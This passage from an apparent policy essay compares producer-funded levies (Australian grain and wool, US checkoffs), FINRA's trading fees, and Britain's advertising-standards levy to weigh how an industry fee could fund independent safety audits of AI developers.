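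The company's board recommended a levy of 2 percent. That rate led on first preferences, with 37.85 percent of votes against 37.35 percent for the existing rate of 1.5 percent. But the existing rate won with 56 percent after lower preferences were counted (Australian Wool Innovation, 2024).

Beef producers have also been reluctant to pay more. Minnesota producers rejected a refundable 50-cent rise in their $1-a-head levy by 380 votes to 377 (Minnesota Department of Agriculture, *Beef Producers Reject Proposed Beef Checkoff Increase*). In Australia, a $1 rise in the levy on grassfed cattle won 54 percent support in November 2026 (Condon 2026, *Where to from here for grassfed cattle levy process?*). A close vote doesn't show whether a levy is too low, because some producers may want to benefit without paying, while others may doubt that the money does any good.

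Most of these levies are compulsory. American growers first tried voluntary programmes, but free riding led some supporters to ask legislators for the power to make everyone pay, according to Choices, an agricultural economics magazine. In the United States, a majority vote usually binds all firms, as Kaiser (2009) of Cornell University explains.

The law may also limit how high an industry can set its levy. The federal potato levy is 3 cents per hundredweight (100 pounds), according to the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Potato Promotion Board*. Under *7 USC 2617*, the rate can't exceed 0.5 percent of the average price growers received over the previous ten years. This limit protects buyers and growers from a very high levy but doesn't prevent one that is too low.

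### When growers want what society wants

*Levy-funded research choices by producers and society* (Alston, Freebairn and James, 2004) compares the levy that would maximise growers' profits with the one that would maximise the combined gains of growers and buyers. In its model, growers are too small to influence the price, and research makes the crop cheaper to produce.

Suppose research cuts the cost of every tonne by $1. Growers produce more, the price falls, and buyers receive part of the saving. A levy of $1 a tonne would have exactly the opposite effect. Growers' share of both the saving and the levy is

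η/(η + ε)

Here η is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and ε is the percentage by which production rises when growers receive 1 percent more. If η and ε are equal, growers bear half the levy and receive half the benefit. Growers and buyers then both gain whenever the research saves more than it costs, so they want the same levy. The same was true of the per-use fee in the worked example, although AI developers, unlike these growers, could influence the price.

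The shares no longer match if research helps some production more than the rest. Suppose the first tonne costs a little over $4 to grow and each further tonne costs $1 more than the last. Buyers would pay a little under $16 for the first tonne and $1 less for each further one. The market settles at 6 tonnes and a price of $10 a tonne. The table shows what happens if a discovery costs growers nothing.

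| Effect of the discovery | Price | Growers' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $18.0 | $18.0 |
| Every tonne costs $1.20 less | $9.40 | $21.8 | $21.8 |
| The sixth tonne costs $1.20 less, and cheaper tonnes save proportionally less | $9.33 | $17.8 | $22.2 |

In the last case, the growers with the highest costs save the most. They expand production, which lowers the price for all growers, including those whose costs have hardly changed. Growers as a group end up slightly worse off, so they wouldn't pay for this research even though it is worth $4 to society.

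Alston and colleagues call this a pivotal shift. If a country neither exports nor imports the crop, the growers' preferred levy, divided by society's, is

(η − ε)/η

For example, if η is 2 and ε is 1, growers choose half the levy that would be best for society. In one illustration, they choose a levy of 0.25 percent of the price, when 0.5 percent would be best for society. If η is no larger than ε, growers choose no levy. Alston and colleagues think this is likely for many crops sold only domestically, because people don't eat much more food when it becomes cheaper.

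Exports reduce the problem because foreign buyers can switch to other countries' crops, which makes demand more responsive to price. If 80 percent of the crop is exported and foreign buyers are fairly sensitive to price, growers choose a levy of 0.38 percent, while the best levy for the country is 0.41 percent. The gap is small partly because the calculation ignores foreign buyers' gains. A similar calculation for one country's AI developers would leave out their users and victims abroad.

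### How unequal shares and outsiders change the levy

The next example uses invented numbers to show how much research growers would buy. Growers bear half of each additional $1 million of levy, and buyers bear the rest through higher prices. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Additional research | Gain to growers and buyers | Growers' gain at a 50 percent share | Growers' gain at a 30 percent share | Total gain if outsiders benefit too |
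|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Second | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.70 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Cost of each $1 million to those counted | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Amount worth buying | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If growers receive half the benefit, they buy $3 million of research, which is also the best amount for growers and buyers together. If they receive only 30 percent, they stop at $2 million. The last column assumes that outsiders gain half as much as growers and buyers do, for example from reduced river pollution. The best amount for society would then be $4 million, but growers would still stop at $3 million or less.

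A government can add to the levy to make up the difference. When Alston and colleagues wrote, Australia matched most research levies dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 percent of the value of farm output. In their model, that rate is right only by coincidence. The best grant is a dollar per dollar of levy when η is 2 and ε is 1, 33 cents when η is 4, and nothing when the shares match. If growers would choose no levy, a matching grant achieves nothing because there is no levy to match.

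These calculations leave out benefits to outsiders, which Alston and colleagues considered small for most Australian research levies. Such benefits would justify a larger grant, but outsiders can also lose if new technology uses up natural resources. Most of the case for spending public money on AI audits depends on benefits to outsiders, so a government can't use the Australian figures to decide how much to add to an audit fund.

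The model also assumes that the levy body maximises growers' total profit, but a vote among growers might not. Growers who don't adopt the new technology pay the levy and then face a lower price, so they may vote no even if the industry as a whole would gain. Levy bodies may respond by funding projects that spread the benefits more evenly but produce less in total. An AI fund could similarly give each member an equal amount of auditing, even if one member's models were much more dangerous than the others'.

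### When processors and retailers have market power

A few large meat packers or supermarket chains between the farm and the shopper may be able to influence prices. Zhang and Sexton (2002), in *Optimal Commodity Promotion when Downstream Markets are Imperfectly Competitive*, find in simulations that this market power always reduces the advertising spending that maximises farmers' own profit.

Zhang and Sexton (2000), in *Optimal Commodity Promotion in Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, an earlier conference version, set out the reasoning. If processors have no market power, a levy on each unit should pay for advertising equal to this share of retail sales:

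ηA/ηP

A 1 percent increase in advertising raises demand by ηA percent, and a 1 percent increase in price reduces it by ηP percent. If farmers pay a lump sum instead and there are no processing costs, the best share for them falls to

ηA/(ηP + ε)

If ηA is 0.05 and ηP and ε are both 1, farmers would spend 5 percent of sales under a per-unit levy but 2.5 percent under a lump sum. The worked example showed the same pattern for AI audits.

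Processors with market power keep part of the extra income from advertising, although they also bear part of the levy. If advertising doesn't change how sensitive shoppers are to price, power over retail prices reduces the best share to

(ηA/ηP)(1 − ξ/H)

Here ξ runs from 0 (full competition) to 1 (monopoly). H is the total response of demand to price, including the effect of smaller advertising budgets when sales fall. With ξ at 0.2 and H at 1, farmers would spend a fifth less of each sales dollar on advertising. But if advertising makes shoppers more sensitive to price, processors can't raise prices as much, which gives farmers another reason to advertise.

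Processors' power over the prices they pay farmers reduces farmers' benefit from advertising more. In Zhang and Sexton's main simulation, a moderate level of this power (0.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1) reduces that benefit by 38 percent, and processors get half of the total benefit that they and farmers receive. If processors have that much power over both farmers and shoppers, farmers' benefit falls by 54 percent.

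Zhang and Sexton also apply the model to American beef, using other researchers' estimates of market power. The best advertising budget for producers is 1.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.3 percent under full competition, and packers take 55 percent of the benefit. *Optimal Generic Advertising in an Imperfectly Competitive Food Industry with Variable Proportions* (Kinnucan 2002) also finds that market power makes American beef producers less willing to pay for advertising. Kinnucan's model lets processors vary how much farm product they use for each unit of food.

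AI developers that sell through cloud companies could face the same problem. Suppose audits make a hospital willing to pay $10 more for an AI service, and a powerful cloud company raises its margin by $6. The developer then gains at most $4 from the audits. Developers with their own cloud businesses would keep more of the value, so they might support a higher fee than those that rely on another company's.

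### Why a high return may not mean underfunding

Evaluators often measure a levy's success with a benefit-cost ratio, which is the value of the benefits divided by the cost, with later amounts counted for less. Another common measure is the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the benefits would repay the cost.

High returns are often taken as a sign that an industry should spend more, since growers appear to be passing up good investments. *Producer-Funded R&D for Prairie Agriculture* (Campbell, Jalili and Vercammen, 2007) found that Canadian prairie growers' associations funded little research despite comparatively large expected returns and plentiful matching grants, and concluded that spending was inefficiently low for both producers and society. *Returns to Program Spending in the Agri-Food Sector* (Thompson, 2011) used rates of return and benefit-cost ratios to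 argue that Canada should move public money into research and promotion and out of programmes that protect farmers against business risks.

But a benefit-cost ratio for a whole programme is an average, and whether to spend more depends on the return on the next dollar. In the research example, spending $2 million brings growers and buyers $4.8 million, a ratio of 2.4. The programme is underfunded at that level, because a third million would bring them another $1.2 million. At $3 million the ratio is still 2.0, but a fourth million would bring in less than it cost.

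An average return can still be informative if we know how quickly returns diminish. Zhang and Sexton assume that the effect of advertising grows with the square root of spending, as the worked example did for audits. The last dollar then always brings half the average return, so an average ratio of 2 means spending is about right and a ratio of 10 means it is much too low. But if the first few advertisements reach everyone who can be persuaded, the average could be 10 while the next dollar achieves nothing.

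The beef figures give a rough estimate of the marginal return on advertising. Zhang and Sexton use 0.012 for the advertising elasticity of demand (ηA) and 0.527 for the price elasticity (ηP), so 1 percent more advertising would let sellers raise the price by about 0.023 percent without losing sales. Suppose an animal sells for $2,000, its meat retails for $3,500, and producers pay the $1 levy on each of three sales. If the whole $3 went to advertising, another 3 cents would add about 80 cents to what shoppers would pay for the meat, a return of about 27 to 1.

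A return that high means either that producers spend far too little on advertising or that its estimated effect is too large. Zhang and Sexton present their beef figures as illustrative, because researchers disagree about how much market power packers have and whether the advertising works. They also question whether shoppers are better off when an advertisement persuades them to pay more.

### Doubts about the levy bodies' own evaluations

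When a levy body commissions an evaluation of its own work, a high estimated return helps it defend its budget. If it also chooses the evaluator, this creates the same conflict of interest as when an AI developer hires its own auditor. The evaluator can raise the estimated return without inventing numbers, by studying the most successful projects or by assuming that nobody else would have done the research.

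An independent evaluator would also struggle because, as Farm Foundation notes, many things affect demand and there is often little data to separate their effects. Freebairn, Goddard and Griffith point out that farmers gain from a levy-funded campaign only if the price they receive after paying the levy rises, so an evaluation has to measure more than sales. Thompson adds that producers may not believe estimates of research returns, or may fear that suppliers and consumers will get the benefits.

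Australian grain growers are currently debating the level of their levy. Most grains carry a levy of 1.02 percent of their value, of which 0.99 percentage points go to research, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Grain levy*. The law does not require growers to vote on the levy regularly. Grain Central's *GPA survey response shows 75pc want cut in R&D levy* (2025) reports that three-quarters of growers who answered a survey wanted a lower research levy, and that research reserves had more than doubled to A$730 million. Grain Producers Australia, which ran the survey, had itself proposed the cut, so its figures call for some caution.

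By June 2026 the reserves had passed A$800 million. Countryman's *GRDC levy queried at WAFarmers conference* reports that a consultant, Paul McKenzie, called for cutting the research levy to 0.01 percent for three years and paying for research from the reserves. The Grains Research and Development Corporation, which spends the levy, replied that research costs were rising and that its planned spending could draw the reserves down. Its managing director said the corporation had a conflict of interest over the rate and had to stay out of any change. He promised growers a full picture of its finances and "the returns they deliver", so growers would depend on the corporation for some of the evidence they need to judge the rate.

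The reserves show that a fund's income can grow faster than its ability to spend it, though they don't prove that the levy is too high, since a fund needs savings for droughts. After a bumper harvest, the corporation received A$223 million from growers in a year for which it had budgeted A$119 million, according to Farmonline. High returns on past research would not show that the corporation could use more money well.

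### Why audits differ from farm research

Farm levies mostly fund work that producers expect to raise their profits. If a research project fails, growers lose only what they spent on it. A safety audit can cost an AI developer far more than the fee, because it may find a problem that delays a product or forces the developer to withdraw it.

Suppose a year of audits costs a group of developers $25 million and raises their profits by $40 million because customers trust them more. The developers would pay for it. But suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the auditors find a flaw that forces one developer to give up $200 million of profit. That adds an average loss of $40 million, so the audits would leave the group $25 million worse off. If the flaw would have done $1 billion of harm to outsiders, the audits would be worth far more to society than they cost, but the developers would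 vote against them.

Developers might also vote for weaker audits that reassured customers but rarely found anything serious. Growers have no similar reason to pay for research that is unlikely to discover anything. The matching-shares result therefore provides little evidence about whether developers would choose thorough audits, even if they chose to spend the right amount.

Part of the Australian grain levy pays for something closer to an audit. Growers pay 0.015 percent of the value of most grains towards the National Residue Survey, which tests farm products for chemical residues and whose results can reflect badly on growers. They pay about 66 times as much for research, but this doesn't show that they underfund testing, which may simply cost less. Growers have a commercial reason to accept testing, because a buyer who finds contaminated grain may stop trusting the whole country's crop.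 AI developers would have a similar reason to fund thorough audits if large customers refused to buy unaudited models and could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

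## Fees that pay for the watchdogs of stockbrokers and advertisers

Unlike most farm levies, the fees that American stockbrokers and British advertisers pay fund watchdogs that check their conduct and can rule against them. Each firm pays according to how much it trades or advertises. Brokers must pay, while advertisers can opt out.

### FINRA's fee on each share sold

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American brokerage firms and punishes those that break them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the firms it regulates help to run it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

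A member firm owes FINRA a Trading Activity Fee whenever it sells shares. The 2026 rate in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* is $0.000195 a share, up to $9.79 a trade, so selling 1,000 shares costs 19.5 cents. That is 0.0004 percent of the sale if the shares are worth $50 each, and about 0.01 percent if they are worth $2. Charging per share has the same drawback as charging per token, because the fee is a larger percentage of the price when the share or token is cheaper.

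A separate fee, which covers the government's costs, depends on the value of the sale instead. According to FINRA's *Information Notice* (2026), its rate rose from zero to $20.60 per million dollars in April 2026. At that rate, the firm owes $1.03 on the $50,000 sale and 4 cents on the $2,000 one.

The Trading Activity Fee helps pay for examinations of member firms, financial monitoring, rulemaking and enforcement, according to FINRA's *Trading Activity Fee*. FINRA's *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees* exempts some sales, such as those that a firm trading only its own money makes on an exchange it belongs to.

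FINRA can't change the rate alone. Its board, which includes both industry and public representatives, approved a multi-year funding plan in March 2024. FINRA filed the fee changes with the SEC that November, and the SEC approved them in January 2025. Under this schedule, the fee per share will be 50 percent higher in 2029 than in 2025. The SEC also invites public comment on fee proposals, as it did in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) for a different charge, of $0.000001 a share, which pays for a national database of trades.

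### Income that rises and falls with trading

The next table combines the fee schedule with figures from FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per share | $0.000166 | $0.000166 | $0.000195 |
| Trading Activity Fee revenue | $384 million | $509 million | $439 million |
| FINRA's operating expenses | $1,320 million | $1,341 million | $1,224 million |
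| Budgeted staff | 4,342 | 4,382 | 3,812 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the rate stayed the same, but revenue rose by 32 percent because trading reached record levels. For 2026, FINRA budgeted for 14 percent less revenue even though the rate had gone up by 17 percent. It forecasts cautiously and expected calmer markets.

The cost of supervising brokers doesn't vary this much from year to year, so FINRA needs reserves. It aims to hold enough to cover at least a year of spending. When fees brought in more than it expected, it returned $50 million of its 2024 fees and $100 million of its 2025 fees to members. An AI audit fund should avoid such refunds because they could help competing AI companies raise prices together.

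FINRA's revenue has grown, but it planned for 13 percent fewer employees in 2026 than in 2025, after a buyout programme and a reorganisation that it says will make it more efficient.

FINRA's largest source of income is a yearly fee on each firm's revenue. The percentage varies with the size of the firm. At 2026 rates, a firm with $50 million of revenue owes about 0.29 percent, while one with $1 billion owes about 0.07 percent. Firms with more than $25 million of revenue must pay at least their three-year average, so one bad year cuts FINRA's income less sharply.

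### Whether FINRA is tough enough on its members

Brokers pay because they can't trade without belonging to FINRA. Thomas explains that companies can choose the stock exchange whose rules they prefer, but brokerage firms have only one body to register with. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. Mandatory membership, backed by these penalties, removes the free riding that a voluntary audit fund would face.

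Compulsion doesn't guarantee good supervision, and two sets of reforms came after investors had lost money. In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, dealers avoided share prices that ended in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public, and it now requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry. The discovery of Bernie Madoff's fraud later led FINRA to create an office for whistleblowers.

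Critics also see a conflict of interest in FINRA spending the fines it imposes. FINRA replies that it sets no target for fines, leaves them out of its budget forecasts and ignores them when setting staff pay. The board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money, and FINRA publishes a list of these uses each year. These safeguards are a good answer to the fear that examiners fine firms to protect their own salaries. But FINRA can use fines to top up low reserves and draw on reserves to delay a fee increase, so members may still benefit a little when FINRA fines someone else.

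According to Thomas, the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, since it might have to take over FINRA's work if it decided otherwise. Past scandals also do not show how much misconduct FINRA's examiners usually miss. Measuring that would require independent re-checks like those in Gujarat.

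### A levy that the watchdog cannot trace

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on whether advertisements are misleading, harmful or offensive. The advertising industry created it in the early 1960s and still pays for most of it through a levy of 0.1 percent on advertising spending, or 0.2 percent for direct mail.

According to the ASA's *Our funding*, the media agency that books the advertising space adds the levy to the advertiser's invoice. Every quarter, the agency passes the money to a separate company, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof), or to a sister company for television and radio, and these two companies fund the ASA. The levy is voluntary, and the ASA says that neither it nor the two finance companies know which advertisers pay.

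An ASA official considering a complaint against a supermarket therefore can't favour it for contributing generously. Collection through agencies also means that an advertiser pays unless it takes action to avoid paying. The secrecy may be less complete for direct mail. Royal Mail Wholesale's *ASBOF has changed address* (2020) tells customers to send levy refund claims to Asbof's treasurer, who would then know who had claimed.

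An AI audit fund could copy the separate collector, but it could not keep the payers anonymous. With five developers, everybody would know who had joined, and the auditors could roughly guess each developer's payment from its published revenue.

The levy is also hard to collect on online advertising, which now makes up about 75 percent of British advertising spending, according to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026). Many businesses buy online advertisements directly from Google or Meta, with no agency to add the levy. Since 2016, some of Google's direct search advertisers have been able to opt in, whereas agencies add the levy by default. Asbof wants to persuade the large platforms to add it to their own customers' bills.

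In 2025, the ASA received £11.1 million through the two finance companies and £1.5 million from other sources, including just over £1 million from digital platforms. It spent £12.7 million and made a small loss, as it had in the two previous years. Meta and TikTok also contribute directly to Asbof. In March 2026, Google and Meta gave extra money while a new taskforce looked for a permanent solution, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. Unlike ordinary advertisers, these funders are known to the ASA, and it needs their help to police online advertising. More About Advertising's *Poachers turn gamekeepers?* (2026) complains that two companies widely blamed for polluting the internet now pay for the policing of its advertising.

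OpenAI may soon face a similar request. Lewis Silkin's *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026) reports that Asbof will discuss funding with the company, which is becoming a major advertiser. The money would pay for checks on advertisements, not on model safety.

### How well the advertising watchdog works

The ASA resolved complaints about 25,397 advertisements in 2025, and its work led advertisers to change or withdraw 22,383, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. (CAP, the Committee of Advertising Practice, writes the codes that the ASA enforces.) These totals are hard to interpret because advertisers changed or withdrew only 2,301 advertisements in the first half of 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *What You Need To Know From The ASA's Latest Strategy* (2026), even though the ASA scanned 40 million, up from 22 million a year earlier. Advertisers may have behaved better, or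 the 2025 total may have included a few very large batches.

Compliance rates are more useful, because they show how many advertisements break the rules instead of how many the ASA caught. The ASA found that 96 percent of nearly 6,000 online alcohol advertisements appeared to follow the rules. Influencers, who promote products on social media, complied much less often. About 57 percent of their advertisements were properly labelled, up from 35 percent in 2021, and 34 percent had no label. The ASA did this checking itself, so the figures are not independent, though its decision to publish the poor influencer results suggests that it was not trying to flatter the industry.

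The most common criticism of the ASA is that it is slow and can't fine anyone. In *Self-regulation of the advertising industry simply isn’t working*, Baroness Hayter says she was still waiting for a ruling eight months after reporting an advertisement for an Alzheimer's "treatment". A campaign report covered in Ecohustler's *New report slams advertising regulator* found that complaints typically take 60 to 115 days, by which time many campaigns have finished. The report cites a McDonald's advertisement about a family bereavement, which the company withdrew after complaints without paying a penalty.

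The ASA addresses the first problem by searching for bad advertisements without waiting for complaints. This work took up 45 percent of its regulatory resources by the end of 2025, compared with 5 percent in 2012. *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, published by the ASA, explains that the ASA can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local authorities that enforce consumer law, but rarely needs to. The threat of referral should worry a company that keeps breaking the rules, but it does little to deter one that plans a single misleading campaign and is happy to withdraw it afterwards.

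The ASA also denies that it goes easy on the companies that fund it, and says it often rules publicly against some of the biggest companies in the world. Anonymous payment makes this claim more believable for individual rulings, but it can't stop the industry as a whole from choosing lenient rules or a small budget. According to the ASA's *The self-regulatory system*, Asbof's members are advertisers, agencies, media companies and their trade bodies, and Asbof is responsible for both the funding and the committee that writes the codes.

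### Why advertisers pay a voluntary levy

The ASA applies the same rules to advertisers whether or not they pay. Those that refuse save one pound in every thousand they spend on advertising, which may be too little to justify an argument with their agency. Media companies can also refuse to run an advertisement that breaks the codes, and trade associations can expel members, so firms that rely on either have reason to cooperate with the system.

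Advertisers also want to avoid stricter regulation. The ASA's chair, Nicky Morgan, writes of growing calls to ban or regulate advertising. A government minister chairs a taskforce on online advertising, with Asbof's chairman as deputy, according to the *Online Advertising Taskforce progress report 2025* from Britain's culture department (DCMS). If the levy collapsed, a public regulator would most likely take over. The industry would have less control over it and might still have to pay for it.

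Supporters argue that the system is also good value. Stephen Woodford, in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry*, notes that Britain's competition regulator must show benefits of at least £10 for every £1 of public money. He suggests that the ASA's return is much higher, because it covers more at lower cost. This is weak evidence, because Woodford runs the advertisers' trade body and broad coverage at low cost doesn't establish what the ASA achieves. It does show that the industry's leaders believe, or want others to believe, that honest advertising is worth paying for.

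The system would be much harder to run for AI audits. Anyone can look at an advertisement, so the ASA can judge a company that hasn't paid or agreed to cooperate. An auditor can send requests to a developer's public model without permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to examine unreleased models, training records or security. A developer that refused to pay into an AI audit fund could therefore avoid both the fee and the most important checks.

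### When membership carries no sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with very little enforcement. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning.

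In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, after allowing for differences in size and type of business. They found no sign that the programme made members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox see this as evidence of how difficult self-regulation is without explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it cleaned up, and that reputation attracted companies that intended only to join. Because companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, some of the gap may reflect which ones chose to join. Non-members may also have copied the members' better practices, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. Even so, a programme that worked well should have given its members a visible advantage.

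An AI audit fund would run the same risk if every developer that paid the fee could advertise its membership. The fund could instead let developers advertise only their audit results, and publish the names of those that failed to fix serious problems. A careless developer would then lose some customers. Expulsion would be a weaker threat to a developer than to a broker, because a broker expelled from FINRA loses its business.

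### A FINRA for artificial intelligence

In April 2026, Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed supervised self-regulation for AI, like that of American finance. Congress would create a federal agency and require the largest AI developers to join an industry body built from the Frontier Model Forum. Every major frontier developer except xAI had joined the Forum when he wrote. The law would give the Forum the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it lacks.

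| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All brokerage firms, more than 3,000 | Developers above a threshold, for example for computing power, revenue or research spending; perhaps a dozen |
| Board | A majority independent of the industry | One seat per member, plus independent directors approved by the agency |
| Funding | Fees on trading, revenue and staff, among others | Fees from developers, on a basis he leaves open |
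| Rule changes | Minor ones start at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them; major ones need approval first | The same two routes, with a deadline for the agency |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | Fines, suspension of a model and, in extreme cases, a permanent bar |

The body could audit developers itself or set rules for outside auditors. For example, if a model scored high enough on a test of biological knowledge to raise concern, its developer would have to complete further safety tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped those tests and released the model, the body could suspend it. The agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

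Compulsory membership is the most valuable feature that Thomas borrows. It deals with free riding, and because Congress would have approved the arrangement, developers could agree on safety standards with much less fear of antitrust law. He criticises California's SB 813, the bill on certifying independent verifiers, partly because its voluntary scheme can't stop developers from competing by cutting corners.

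The proposed board would give each developer a seat, whereas FINRA has too many members to do the same. With twelve developers, the board would need thirteen independent directors to outvote them. Thomas says the board should balance the two groups but doesn't specify an independent majority. He would also let developers lend their safety researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. This would bring in expertise that the government lacks, but employees of the companies being audited would then help write the rules.

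Thomas accepts that the industry might capture the body, but points out that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. An open process with public comment would make some of that influence visible. He also argues that a dozen developers are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom someone like Madoff can hide. Having so few developers does make the agency's job easier, but it also makes it easier for them to organise within the body against a strict audit or a higher budget.

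On funding, Mark Thomas says only that with fees, the body would not have to rely on Congress for a yearly budget and could pay market wages. When he shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, he acknowledged that many details of the scheme's governance were still unspecified. If AI companies paid FINRA's 2026 revenue fee, Anthropic would owe about $70 million a year and OpenAI about $34 million, based on their third-quarter revenue. The total of $104 million is close to what a flat fee of 0.1 percent would raise.

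The law would also have to settle who can raise the fee. FINRA itself proposed the increases in its Trading Activity Fee that the SEC approved in 2025. The power to reject proposals protects members and customers from paying too much, which makes sense when the regulator wants a bigger budget. AI developers, however, are more likely to propose too little. Thomas would give the agency the final say over the body's rules. The agency could correct the developers' bias if that authority included the power to order a higher fee. If it could only approve or reject the board's proposals, the developers could keep the fee low by never asking for more.
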